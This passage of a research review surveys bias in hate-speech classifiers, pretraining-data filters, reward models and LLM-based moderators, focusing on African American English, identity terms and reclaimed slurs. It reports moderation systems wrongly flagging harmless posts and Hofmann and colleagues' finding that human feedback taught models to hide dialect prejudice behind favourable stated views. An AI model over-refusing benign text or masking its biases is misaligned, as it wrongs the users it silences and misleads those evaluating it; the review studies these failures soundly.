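Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, further pretrained copies of RoBERTa on left-leaning or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. They wanted to know whether text that is not openly hateful could still make a classifier unfair. They filtered out potentially hateful content to avoid creating hateful models. They then fine-tuned every copy on the same hate speech data with the same settings.

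The classifiers performed about equally well overall but differed significantly in how they handled hate speech against different identity groups. Since only the pretraining text varied, the differences must come from that text or from chance variation in training. This is more direct evidence than a correlation that bias transfers from pretraining to moderation. But it doesn't show that associations between groups and hostile words were responsible, because left-leaning and right-leaning sources also differ in topics and vocabulary.

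Studies of other tasks support the view that some effects of pretraining survive fine-tuning. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three language models to give "women" and "men" equal probability as answers to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" They then fine-tuned the models to predict people's income, employment or credit risk. Gender gaps shrank in 23 of 27 comparisons, though often only slightly, and two of Llama's three gaps on the credit data roughly doubled. The method directly changes the model's predictions about men and women, which may explain why it did better than SentDebias. The researchers did not test it on toxicity.

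*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. Like content classifiers, they learn from human judgements to turn text into a number. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about personal achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about love and friendship. The difference appeared even when the researchers trained both kinds on identical data, and it was already present in the pretrained models. The tests concern values rather than social groups, but they show that models trained on the same labels can still score the same words differently.

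The choice of pretrained model can also affect how much of a classifier's bias comes from pretraining and how much from the fine-tuning labels. In *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025), a study of Bengali sentiment classifiers, the direction of gender bias often changed with the fine-tuning dataset. However, classifiers built on a multilingual version of BERT were more likely to keep a consistent bias than those built on a Bengali version.

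### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a model on thousands of labelled examples, which can override an association from pretraining. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights and supplies only instructions and perhaps a few examples, so more of the original bias should remain. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) found correlations consistent with this in four models from the Llama, Mistral and Falcon families.

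Their main test used sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They first compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, then asked it the question as a multiple-choice prompt. The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher. Adding up to 100 worked examples to the prompt for one Llama model never lowered the correlation below 0.90. On a separate question-answering test, correlations were at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.47 for sexual orientation.

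These figures are much higher than the 0.59 for Wikipedia comments, but the comparison is uneven. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same measure and the same sentences before and after prompting, whereas Steed's team compared the sentiment of predicted words with errors on comments. Prompting also doesn't change the model, so Sivakumar's team in effect asked the same model the same question in two ways. They make no claim about causation.

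Prompting can reduce the amount of bias even when the correlation remains high. In the largest Llama model, a plain prompt cut the average bias from 22 to 10 percent, while the correlation stayed at 0.94. The model still leaned towards men for some occupations and women for others, but less strongly. Simple instructions to avoid bias made little difference to the smaller Llama model, but telling it the opposite of the stereotypes, for example that all flutists are men and all drummers are women, reversed the correlation to −0.62.

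None of these tests involved moderation. A model's choice between nurse and surgeon depends directly on its gender associations, while in moderation the model has to decide whether a post breaks a rule. A comparable test would measure a model's associations with "gay" or "Muslim", change them, and then count how many more harmless posts it flags under the same prompt.

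## Toxicity filters applied to the training text of language models

Developers usually filter web text before pretraining a language model on it. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveyed 55 technical papers on language models and found eight strategies for removing harmful text, some based on word lists and some on trained classifiers. Besides misjudging posts, a biased classifier can therefore change how much text by or about a group later models learn from.

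### Why developers filter

Language models reproduce toxic language from their training text. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) measured this by training a model on C4, a large collection of web pages. They gave it the openings of 100,000 web sentences, had it continue each one 25 times, and scored the continuations with Perspective. They then trained the same model on versions of C4 that excluded pages Perspective had scored above a chosen threshold.

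| Highest Perspective score allowed | Pages kept | Harmless openings with at least one toxic continuation | Toxic openings with at least one toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

Human raters agreed that filtering made the models less toxic, but these thresholds are very strict. Hutchinson and colleagues found that Perspective gave "I am a person" a score of 0.08, which is above the lowest threshold.

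Perspective also overestimated how much toxicity remained. After the strongest interventions, human raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. With the strictest training filter, 30 percent of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

### The C4 blocklist

C4 had already been through a cruder filter. Its makers started from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and deleted every page that contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions, and it includes the word "sex" as well as slurs.

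Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist had removed 8 percent of the pages (30 million of 395 million) but 21 percent of the text, probably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31 percent fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

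Among the identity terms Dodge and colleagues checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear on removed pages. They read a sample of 50 such pages and classed 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" as non-offensive or non-sexual. Several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sample was the kind of material the blocklist targets.

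They also estimated each page's dialect with Blodgett's program, the one that earlier studies had used on tweets.

| Most likely dialect | Pages removed by the blocklist | Share of the pages left in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English (AAE) | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The program works poorly on web pages. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three AAE speakers read pages from C4 that it had classed as AAE. They found features of AAE in 45 percent of the pages with scores between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23 percent of those with scores above 0.9. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42 percent removal rate therefore partly reflects the removal of pages about hip-hop. It may still understate the loss of real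 AAE, because the readers found AAE more often in the removed pages than in those that were kept.

C4 contains so little AAE more because of its sources than because of the blocklist. Without the blocklist, pages classed as AAE would still make up only 0.11 percent of C4, by Deas and colleagues' count. Other filters may also matter more than the blocklist, such as the one that discards pages unless a program is at least 99 percent sure they are in English.

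Not all of the remaining AAE is authentic. The readers thought that 51 percent of the C4 pages with AAE features probably weren't by native speakers. Some of these pages were corporate social media posts imitating the dialect.

### Filters that learn from labels

A blocklist's bias comes from which words are on it and who uses them, not from labelled examples. It treats a sex education page and pornography alike if both contain the same listed words. A trained classifier can in principle tell the two apart, but it can also learn the biases in its labelled examples. The toxicity filter for Dolma, an open collection of training text, was trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments. Labels that people made for comment moderation can therefore affect which text a language model is trained on.

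Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters that screen web pages for language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen gave lower average scores to pages classed as African American English (AAE) than to white-aligned pages, which makes them more likely to discard the AAE pages. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good writing. However, the researchers classed pages as AAE if Blodgett's program scored them at 0.8 or above, and their own readers had found AAE features in fewer than a third of the C4 pages in that range. The filters may therefore be reacting largely to hip-hop vocabulary. When the team used text from known AAE sources instead, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of natural speech higher than lyrics and tweets.

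Even quality filters that don't target toxicity can favour some authors. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), filters trained on Wikipedia and a similar web collection tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. *AboutMe* (2024) applied ten filters to websites where people describe themselves and found that the removal rate varied with the author's occupation.

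Transgender people are another group whose mentions filters remove unusually often. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined web sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's blocklist had flagged 76.8 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. The sample left out sentences that no filter had flagged, so these percentages don't apply to all sentences about each group. A second word list, mostly racist and misogynist slurs, flagged sentences mentioning cisgender people slightly more often.

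Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of the text that the filters flagged. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the students would probably have kept a smaller share of a typical sample.

### What filtered models lose

Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(next word | earlier words))

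A perplexity of 100 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 100 equally likely tokens (words or parts of words). When trained on unfiltered text, Welbl and colleagues' model had a perplexity of about 118 on white-aligned tweets and 252 on AAE tweets. Filtering the training text with Perspective made the model's predictions worse for both, but more so for AAE.

Swearing could explain part of that difference, since a model trained on cleaner text will predict swear words badly in any dialect. Swearing is less likely to explain the results on Wikipedia sentences. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about women. Among ethnic groups, filtering had the strongest effect on sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Here, the filter seems to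 have removed useful information about people along with the abuse.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar losses without changing the pretraining text. They started from a finished GPT-2 and "detoxified" it in four ways, all using comments that people had labelled for Jigsaw:

- They trained it further on non-toxic comments.
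- They used a toxicity classifier to adjust its internal state as it wrote (a method called PPLM).
- They combined its word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on the comments (GeDi).
- They generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

PPLM multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high for AAE as for white-aligned English. GeDi at its strongest setting raised that ratio to almost 400. In online workers' comparisons with the original GPT-2, the quality of the detoxified models' continuations fell further after AAE openings than after white-aligned ones, especially in keeping to the topic.

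Xu and colleagues blame spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict a label without being the reason for it. In the training comments, as in the datasets behind earlier classifiers, AAE and group names predict the label "toxic", so a model that learns to avoid whatever predicts toxicity will also avoid the dialect and the names. This explanation fits the finding that stronger detoxification widened the gap, but the team did not test it directly by repeating the experiment with corrected labels.

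Xu and colleagues' AAE result has another weakness. The white-aligned tweets were versions of the AAE tweets that online workers had rewritten in standard English. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) point out that the workers also made the tweets more formal and often dropped swear words. Xu and colleagues excluded tweets that Perspective classified as toxic, which should have reduced the difference in swearing but not in formality. This criticism does not affect their result for mentions of minorities, which came from other tweets.

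### Reward models and dialect

Dialect bias can enter again after pretraining, when developers use reward models to teach a chatbot which answers people prefer. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. When software translated the prompts and answers into African American English (AAE), the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average. All 17 also scored the standard English answers higher than the translated ones, even when the prompt was in AAE.

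Some of this could be due to unnatural translations. On pairs of texts written by people, nine of the models gave higher scores to the AAE versions, six gave higher scores to the standard English versions, and two showed no significant difference. Those texts were mostly tweets, which reward models don't normally score, so neither test is ideal. The evidence that accuracy falls on translated text is stronger than the evidence of a general bias against AAE.

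It is also unclear how a chatbot should reply to someone who writes in AAE. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

### The proposed feedback loop

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, describe pretraining filters, poor handling of AAE and biased reward models as parts of one chain, in which the shortage of training text directly causes the later problems. Their own experiment tested how two chatbots responded to different prompts, not whether filtering caused the differences. If the resulting models then become classifiers and filters themselves, the chain becomes a loop:

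| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Classifiers learn from labelled posts to over-flag AAE and the names of some groups. | Measured in several datasets |
| 2. Filters remove more of the text by or about those groups. | Measured by Dodge and colleagues and Deas and colleagues, though with an unreliable test for AAE |
| 3. Models trained on the remaining text predict such language less well. | Measured by Welbl and colleagues |
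| 4. Classifiers built on those models treat the groups less fairly. | Inferred |
| 5. Those classifiers filter the text for the next models, and the bias grows. | Models already help to filter text, but the growth in bias is inferred |

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Welbl and colleagues came closest to testing it when they built a toxicity classifier on their most strictly filtered model. Its F1 was 0.73, compared with 0.78 for one built on the unfiltered model. The overall loss is small, and the scores don't show whether the errors fell more heavily on any group. Halevy and colleagues' results give some reason to expect little effect, since their classifier without pretraining over-flagged AAE about as much as BERT did.

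Filtering a language model's training text could make a classifier built on that model fairer. A toxicity filter removes pages where "gay" appears beside insults, and those pages are one source of the association between the word and insults. It also removes harmless pages that could have weakened the association. Perplexity doesn't show which effect is larger. To find out, researchers could fine-tune the filtered and unfiltered models on the same labelled posts and compare their false positive rates for each group.

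The practice in the fifth step already exists. The filter for FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, was trained on ratings by Meta's Llama 3. Deas and colleagues classed only 0.0009 percent of the collection's pages as AAE, the lowest share in any collection they examined. But the filter selects for educational value, so this share is not evidence that bias has grown from one model to the next.

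### Alternatives to filtering the training text

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web text. Some developers have skipped quality filters too. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) gives Dolma and RefinedWeb as examples, and notes that RefinedWeb's developers put more effort into removing duplicates instead. Deas and colleagues found that both collections contain about 0.12 percent AAE, which is more than C4 but still very little.

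Developers can also train on unfiltered text and filter the model's output instead. Welbl and colleagues generated up to four continuations of each opening with a model trained this way, stopping at the first that a separate classifier scored as almost certainly harmless. This cut the share of harmless openings that received a toxic continuation from 44 to 5 percent, compared with 17 percent for the strictest training filter. The model still learns from text in AAE and about minorities, but a biased classifier can block similar output. Welbl and colleagues also proved that such a bias may barely change perplexity, even if the classifier rejects every sentence about female actors.

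Other methods change the finished model. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way for a model to detoxify itself without an outside classifier, which would avoid importing that classifier's bias. *UniDetox* (2025) uses specially generated text from one version of GPT-2 to make other models less toxic.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tries to restore a model's handling of the dialect instead. All six models tested tended to favour standard English continuations even when the preceding text was in AAE. The researchers calculated the average difference between a model's internal states for AAE and standard English versions of the same tweets, then added a multiple of that difference at four layers while the model ran. This shifted the models towards matching the user's dialect about twice as much as the best of the other methods tested,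 which included prompting and fine-tuning. A model that continues AAE more naturally might also classify AAE posts more fairly, but the experiment did not measure moderation errors.

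## Large language models used as moderators

A platform that moderates by prompting a large language model doesn't need to train it on labelled posts. This should prevent many unfair errors if they come mainly from labelled examples, but not if they come mainly from the model's general training text.

### Written policies and safety models

*Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical prompt. The model is told that it is a policy expert, given the policy and the text, and asked whether the text violates the policy. The answer must start with "Safe" or "Unsafe", and an unsafe verdict must list the categories violated. To change the rules, a platform only has to edit the prompt.

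Some platforms instead use a safety model, which is a language model that its developer has fine-tuned to recognise harmful text. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, describe several. Meta's Llama Guard 3 sorts text into 14 categories of hazard. Google's ShieldGemma reads a written policy, and its score depends on how likely it is to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the text breaks that policy:

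score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.20, the score is 0.6. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the text counts as a violation.

For the moderation task, prompting a general-purpose model removes two of the four places where bias can enter: the choice of labelled posts and the labellers' judgements. The pretraining text still matters, and Sivakumar and colleagues found that prompted models largely keep their original gender associations. The wording of the rules matters more, because the model reads them each time it makes a decision. Human judgements can still introduce bias, because developers train chat models on people's ratings of their answers.

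Safety models keep all four sources of bias. Machlovi and colleagues built one called SafePhi by fine-tuning Microsoft's Phi-4 on ten labelled datasets. One dataset was Davidson's collection of tweets, whose "offensive" labels are correlated with African American English (AAE). Another was HateXplain, where Hartmann and colleagues found that 85 percent of the sentences containing any of 34 neutral identity words had a hate speech label. A third consisted of Reddit comments containing slurs. Machlovi's team marked 98 percent of these comments as unsafe, and the unsafe class includes a category for non-derogatory uses.

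SafePhi had an average F1 of 0.89 on held-out posts, compared with 0.77 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.74 for Llama Guard. The comparison favours SafePhi, because the test posts came from the same ten datasets as its training posts. Some of the other two systems' answers that were marked wrong also look reasonable. For example, a tweet about eating yellow snow as a child is labelled unsafe, but all three systems classified it as safe.

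### Dialect prejudice behind favourable stated views

The best-known evidence that language models are biased against African American English (AAE) comes from *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The study adapted the matched-guise test from sociolinguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers' characters.

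The researchers gave each model a prompt such as "A person who says '...' tends to be", with a tweet in the gap, and recorded how likely the model was to continue with each of a list of adjectives. They did this for 2,019 AAE tweets and for standard English versions with the same meaning. The association of an adjective x with AAE is

average over the pairs of ln [ P(x after the AAE tweet) / P(x after the standard tweet) ]

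If "rude" has a probability of 0.02 after an AAE tweet and 0.01 after the standard version, that pair contributes ln 2, or 0.69. Like WEAT, the score measures a difference, so a high value for "rude" does not mean that the model would describe most AAE speakers as rude.

The researchers never mentioned race in these prompts, but they asked about Black people directly in separate ones. The table shows the five most strongly associated adjectives for three OpenAI models.

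| Model | Prompts that name Black people | Prompts that contain AAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

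OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but not GPT-3, with human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives for Black people rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For AAE, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change well within what chance could produce. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback taught the models to hide their racism without removing it. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of human feedback. Larger models understood AAE better and showed less prejudice when the prompt named Black people, but they showed more prejudice when the prompt contained AAE.

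The prejudice also affected hypothetical decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7 percent of defendants who used African American English (AAE) and 62.1 percent of those who used standard English. The models also matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard English.

GPT-3 and several older models in the study were not trained on human feedback, so their prejudice must come from general text. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that web pages mocking AAE are one source. For dialect, this is stronger evidence of bias from pretraining than the 2017 word association test, which used names. However, the experiment did not include moderation. A model that associates AAE with "rude" and "aggressive" might be quicker to decide that an AAE post breaks a rule against abuse, but that needs separate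 testing.

Online workers wrote the study's standard English tweets, so the versions may differ in formality and swearing as well as dialect, a weakness shared by Xu's experiment. Hofmann's team got broadly the same results with unrelated AAE and standard English tweets, which avoids the problem of rewriting but introduces differences in topic.

### Dialect tests on newer models

Two years later, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs to test Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as politeness and aggression.

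When the models rated tweets one at a time, all three gave the standard English versions better ratings, but most of the gaps were small or moderate. The effect size d was about 0.6 to 0.7 for ratings of "articulate" and below 0.2 for ratings of "determined". When the models saw both versions side by side, the gaps grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. Moderators usually judge one post at a time, so the smaller gaps are probably a better guide to moderation.

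In the side-by-side test, telling DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model which tweet was in AAE widened the gaps further. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts Hofmann's results, but the two experiments tested different things. Hofmann's favourable answers came from prompts that named Black people and contained no AAE. The result does contrast with Sap's experiment, in which human labellers called fewer AAE tweets offensive when they knew the dialect, so giving a language model the same information may not make it more lenient.

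In two other tests, the models classified tweets, which is closer to what a moderator does. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, six models labelled the AAE and standard English versions of a tweet as positive, negative or neutral. The labels differed for between 15 and 53 percent of pairs, depending on the model. Software translated the AAE tweets into standard English, so some of the disagreement could come from changes in meaning. For Gemma-3, the most consistent of the six, restricting the test to more reliable translations only reduced the figure from 15 to 13 percent.

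*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested systems that detect emotions. The best-performing models wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in AAE tweets than in other tweets, and GPT-4o-mini missed joy in AAE tweets about 3.5 to 4 times as often. Anger is not the same as abuse, but a moderator that mistakes a joyful post for an angry one has misread it before deciding whether it is abusive.

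Unlike the results on moderation, results on how chatbots answer people who write in African American English (AAE) suggest more lenient treatment. Haq and Saldías found that Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B refused more requests when users said they were Black, but almost none when the instruction was in AAE. The answers to AAE instructions were also less sanitised, especially on politics and religion. A model that replies to AAE speakers less cautiously could still moderate their posts more harshly.

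### Flags on harmless text about different groups

In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Anigboro, Crawford and colleagues (2024) compared Perspective, Llama Guard 2, Claude 3 Haiku, Google's text moderation service and OpenAI's moderation service. Claude 3 Haiku is a general-purpose model, and they gave it a moderation prompt published by its developer, Anthropic.

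The researchers used more than 570,000 texts from seven datasets. About 544,000 were comments, tweets, forum posts and template sentences. The rest were longer and included film plots and television episode summaries, which stood in for the kind of story people write with AI. The researchers used age ratings to decide which film and television texts a moderator should accept. They sorted texts into nine identity groups using existing tags, word lists and Wikipedia categories.

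To measure speech suppression, the researchers took the false positive ratio that Steed and colleagues used for identity terms and applied it to whole groups, dividing the false positive rate on texts about a group by the rate on all texts. For systems that give scores, they divided the group's median score on acceptable texts by the overall median. This second ratio can exaggerate a problem, since medians of 0.02 and 0.01 give a ratio of 2, though neither score would get a post removed.

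The table gives the worst-affected group for each system and its ratio.

| System | Comments, tweets and other short texts | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective (scores) | LGBT, 1.58 | Non-Christian religions, 1.20 |
| Google (scores) | Non-Christian religions, 1.21 | Non-Christian religions, 3.50 |
| OpenAI (scores) | Non-Christian religions, 3.37 | Women, 2.16 |
| OpenAI (flags) | Non-Christian religions, 2.19 | Men, 6.44 |
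| Llama Guard 2 (flags) | White people, 2.33 | Non-Christian religions, 1.79 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (flags) | White people, 1.97 | Men, 3.10 |

Non-Christian religions had high ratios across the systems. In the short texts, the marginalised group in each category was generally worse off than the dominant one, except for race. In regressions that controlled for length and slurs, texts about most groups, including men and white people, were more likely to be wrongly flagged or to get higher scores than texts about no group. The main exceptions were Christians and straight people.

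The hostile words that surround marginalised groups in general text don't by themselves explain the results for white people. One possible explanation is that posts mentioning white people are often arguments about race, which are hard to judge.

The ratio of 6.44 for men is probably misleading. More than half of the longer texts about men came from a dataset that the researchers sorted using word lists, and the list for men includes several common swear words. A text could therefore count as about men because it contained a word that makes moderation systems more likely to flag it. The table also shows the worst of nine groups each time, which is more likely to be a group with few texts and unstable results.

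Among the three systems that returned a verdict, the overall false positive rates were also high, at 19 percent for OpenAI's service, 20 percent for Llama Guard and 30 percent for Claude 3 Haiku. Claude 3 Haiku was the only prompted general-purpose model, and it might have done better with a different prompt.

### Commercial services that over-flag and under-flag

Anigboro and colleagues chose not to count harmful text that a system misses. In their 2024 audit of five commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues counted both missed harmful text and harmless text that was wrongly flagged. The table shows two of their four datasets, HateXplain, which contains short, explicit posts, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which contains many veiled stereotypes.

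| Service | HateXplain: wrongly flagged | HateXplain: missed | SBIC: wrongly flagged | SBIC: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

OpenAI's service, which also filters text for ChatGPT, wrongly flagged 41 percent of acceptable posts in one dataset and missed 53 percent of hateful posts in the other. All five services relied heavily on explicit words, so they tended to flag harmless posts that contained such words and miss hateful posts that did not.

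The auditors read about 2,000 of the errors on HateXplain and ToxiGen to find their causes. Dialect explained about 7 percent of the false positives from OpenAI and Amazon. Reclaimed slurs explained 10 percent of OpenAI's false positives, the highest share for any service. Counter-speech, which answers or quotes hateful remarks to oppose them, explained between 6 and 9 percent for each service. Among the hateful posts that the services missed, between 19 and 28 percent expressed the hate indirectly, and between 8 and 15 percent referred to the target by an unusual name.

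Some results suggest progress. When Hartmann and colleagues swapped the identity words in otherwise identical sentences, OpenAI's scores changed the least overall. OpenAI's service also ranked hateful ToxiGen posts above acceptable ones 87 percent of the time, more often than any other service. But Hartmann and colleagues report that it missed 33 percent of the hateful posts, which doesn't match the 70 percent accuracy they report for it on the same data. With equal numbers of hateful and acceptable posts, that accuracy implies that it missed about 54 percent of the hateful ones.

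### Moderation decisions across dialects

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, compared moderation decisions across dialects by testing filters that check requests to image generators. They used GPT-5.4 to translate 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless requests into African American English (AAE) and four other varieties of English.

NSFW-T, an open classifier built on a smaller version of BERT, wrongly flagged 15.6 percent of the harmless requests in standard English, 32.4 percent in AAE and 43.8 percent in Chicano English. It scored a request for a photograph of an unmade bed at 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in AAE. The rate of wrongly flagged requests was lower for Jamaican English than for standard English, at 8 percent.

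OpenAI's moderation service did much better on harmless requests, wrongly flagging about 5 of the 2,400 in standard English and 2 in AAE. But it caught only 30.0 percent of the harmful requests in standard English, 26.9 percent in AAE and 25.4 percent in Jamaican English. Because it flags so few requests of any kind, its low false positive rate is not strong evidence that it interprets AAE correctly. The lower detection rates in AAE and Jamaican English suggest that dialect can make a newer system too lenient instead of too strict.

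Ghimire suggested that classifiers treat unfamiliar language as toxic. To test a similar idea, Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to the standard requests until the errors shifted the requests' embeddings about as far as translation into a dialect had. These errors hardly changed NSFW-T's false positive rate, so NSFW-T was reacting to features of the dialects rather than to unfamiliar text in general.

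They also fine-tuned their own version of the classifier. When all the labelled requests were in standard English, the false positive rates for the dialects differed from the rate for standard English by 11.5 percentage points on average, although the result varied widely between training runs. When 1 percent of the labelled requests were in dialect, the difference was about 0.1 points.

The pretrained model was the same each time, so a small number of labelled examples was enough to correct whatever bias it contributed. Correcting the bias on real posts would probably take more examples, because the test requests came from the same sources and translation software as the training requests. No native speakers checked the translations. One AAE translation uses "da" for "the" and "o'" for "of", which looks more like a caricature than like most people's writing.

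### Reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang's audit, published in November 2026, tests whether language models recognise slurs that a community has reclaimed. It uses 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs (the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women). At least five members of the relevant community had judged each use as reclaimed or derogatory, and about 59 percent were reclaimed.

The four moderation systems were Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, OpenAI's omni-moderation and WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers paired them with four general-purpose models: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, GPT-4o and WildLlama. To measure how well each system agreed with the community, they used Cohen's kappa:

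κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where almost every score was negative. A program that labeled every post as reclaimed would have been right 59 percent of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service were more accurate than that, and only when the prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory uses.

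WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post. Its developers designed it to check people's requests to chatbots, so it may have been unsuited to social media posts. The general-purpose models did no better as a group than the moderation systems. Perspective ranked near the bottom, which suggests that language models are at least a modest improvement on older classifiers.

Some of the disagreement may arise because the community members were told to suppose that the post's author belonged to the group. A model given only the post has to infer this, a limitation Davidson and colleagues had already pointed out in older classifiers. The failure on the n-word is still worrying because AAE speakers use its reclaimed form so widely.

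On balance, the definitions made Gemma 2's labels more accurate and those of Llama 3.1 and WildLlama less accurate. For ShieldGemma, the researchers added a sentence to the policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, and its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. They attribute this to greater leniency in general, because the scores for derogatory posts fell too. But the scores for reclaimed posts fell further, by 0.13 compared with 0.06, so the added sentence may also have helped the model distinguish the two slightly.

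The researchers could not change the policies of Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard through the prompt. A platform that finds one of them removing reclaimed language therefore has to retrain or replace the system.

### Repairs for language models

Fine-tuning can reduce some dialect bias. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give each AAE tweet the ratings it had given the standard English version. When the model then rated tweets one at a time, the gaps between dialects shrank for traits such as laziness and incoherence but grew for others, including rudeness and aggression, the two most relevant to moderation. Asking for fair ratings in the prompt sometimes worked better, but the results depended heavily on the wording.

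Another approach gives the model knowledge that general text lacks. For *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) worked with 22 members of Bangladesh's Hindu and Chakma minorities to collect 132 examples of insensitive remarks, with explanations of why each was hurtful. Many such remarks contain no insult. They might, for example, describe the use of idols in worship as wrong or a minority's food as disgusting.

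Mod-Guide uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for passages relevant to a new post and adds them to the prompt. GPT-4 then writes its feedback from a prompt that includes the community's explanations. A community can add or correct an example without retraining the model.

Two experts assessed the accuracy of the feedback, and 15 people from majority and minority communities judged how useful it was. Das and colleagues report that the retrieved explanations made the feedback more accurate in context. Opinions of its usefulness differed by ethnicity but not by religion, though 15 people are too few to be confident in either result.

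The method is meant to catch remarks that an ordinary moderator would miss, and the study did not measure false positives. A collection made up entirely of hurtful remarks about Hindu worship could make a model more likely to flag any post on the subject, as lopsided examples did for the word "gay" in Google's classifier. Adding harmless posts by Hindu and Chakma writers might prevent this, and would let researchers test whether the tool flags such posts.

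## Wrongful removals on social media platforms

A platform may remove a post because a classifier flagged it, another user reported it, a moderator misread it, or the platform's rules forbid it. Studies of people whose posts were removed show the actual harm more directly than tests on collected sentences do, but they make it harder to tell what caused an error.

### Posts about experiencing racism

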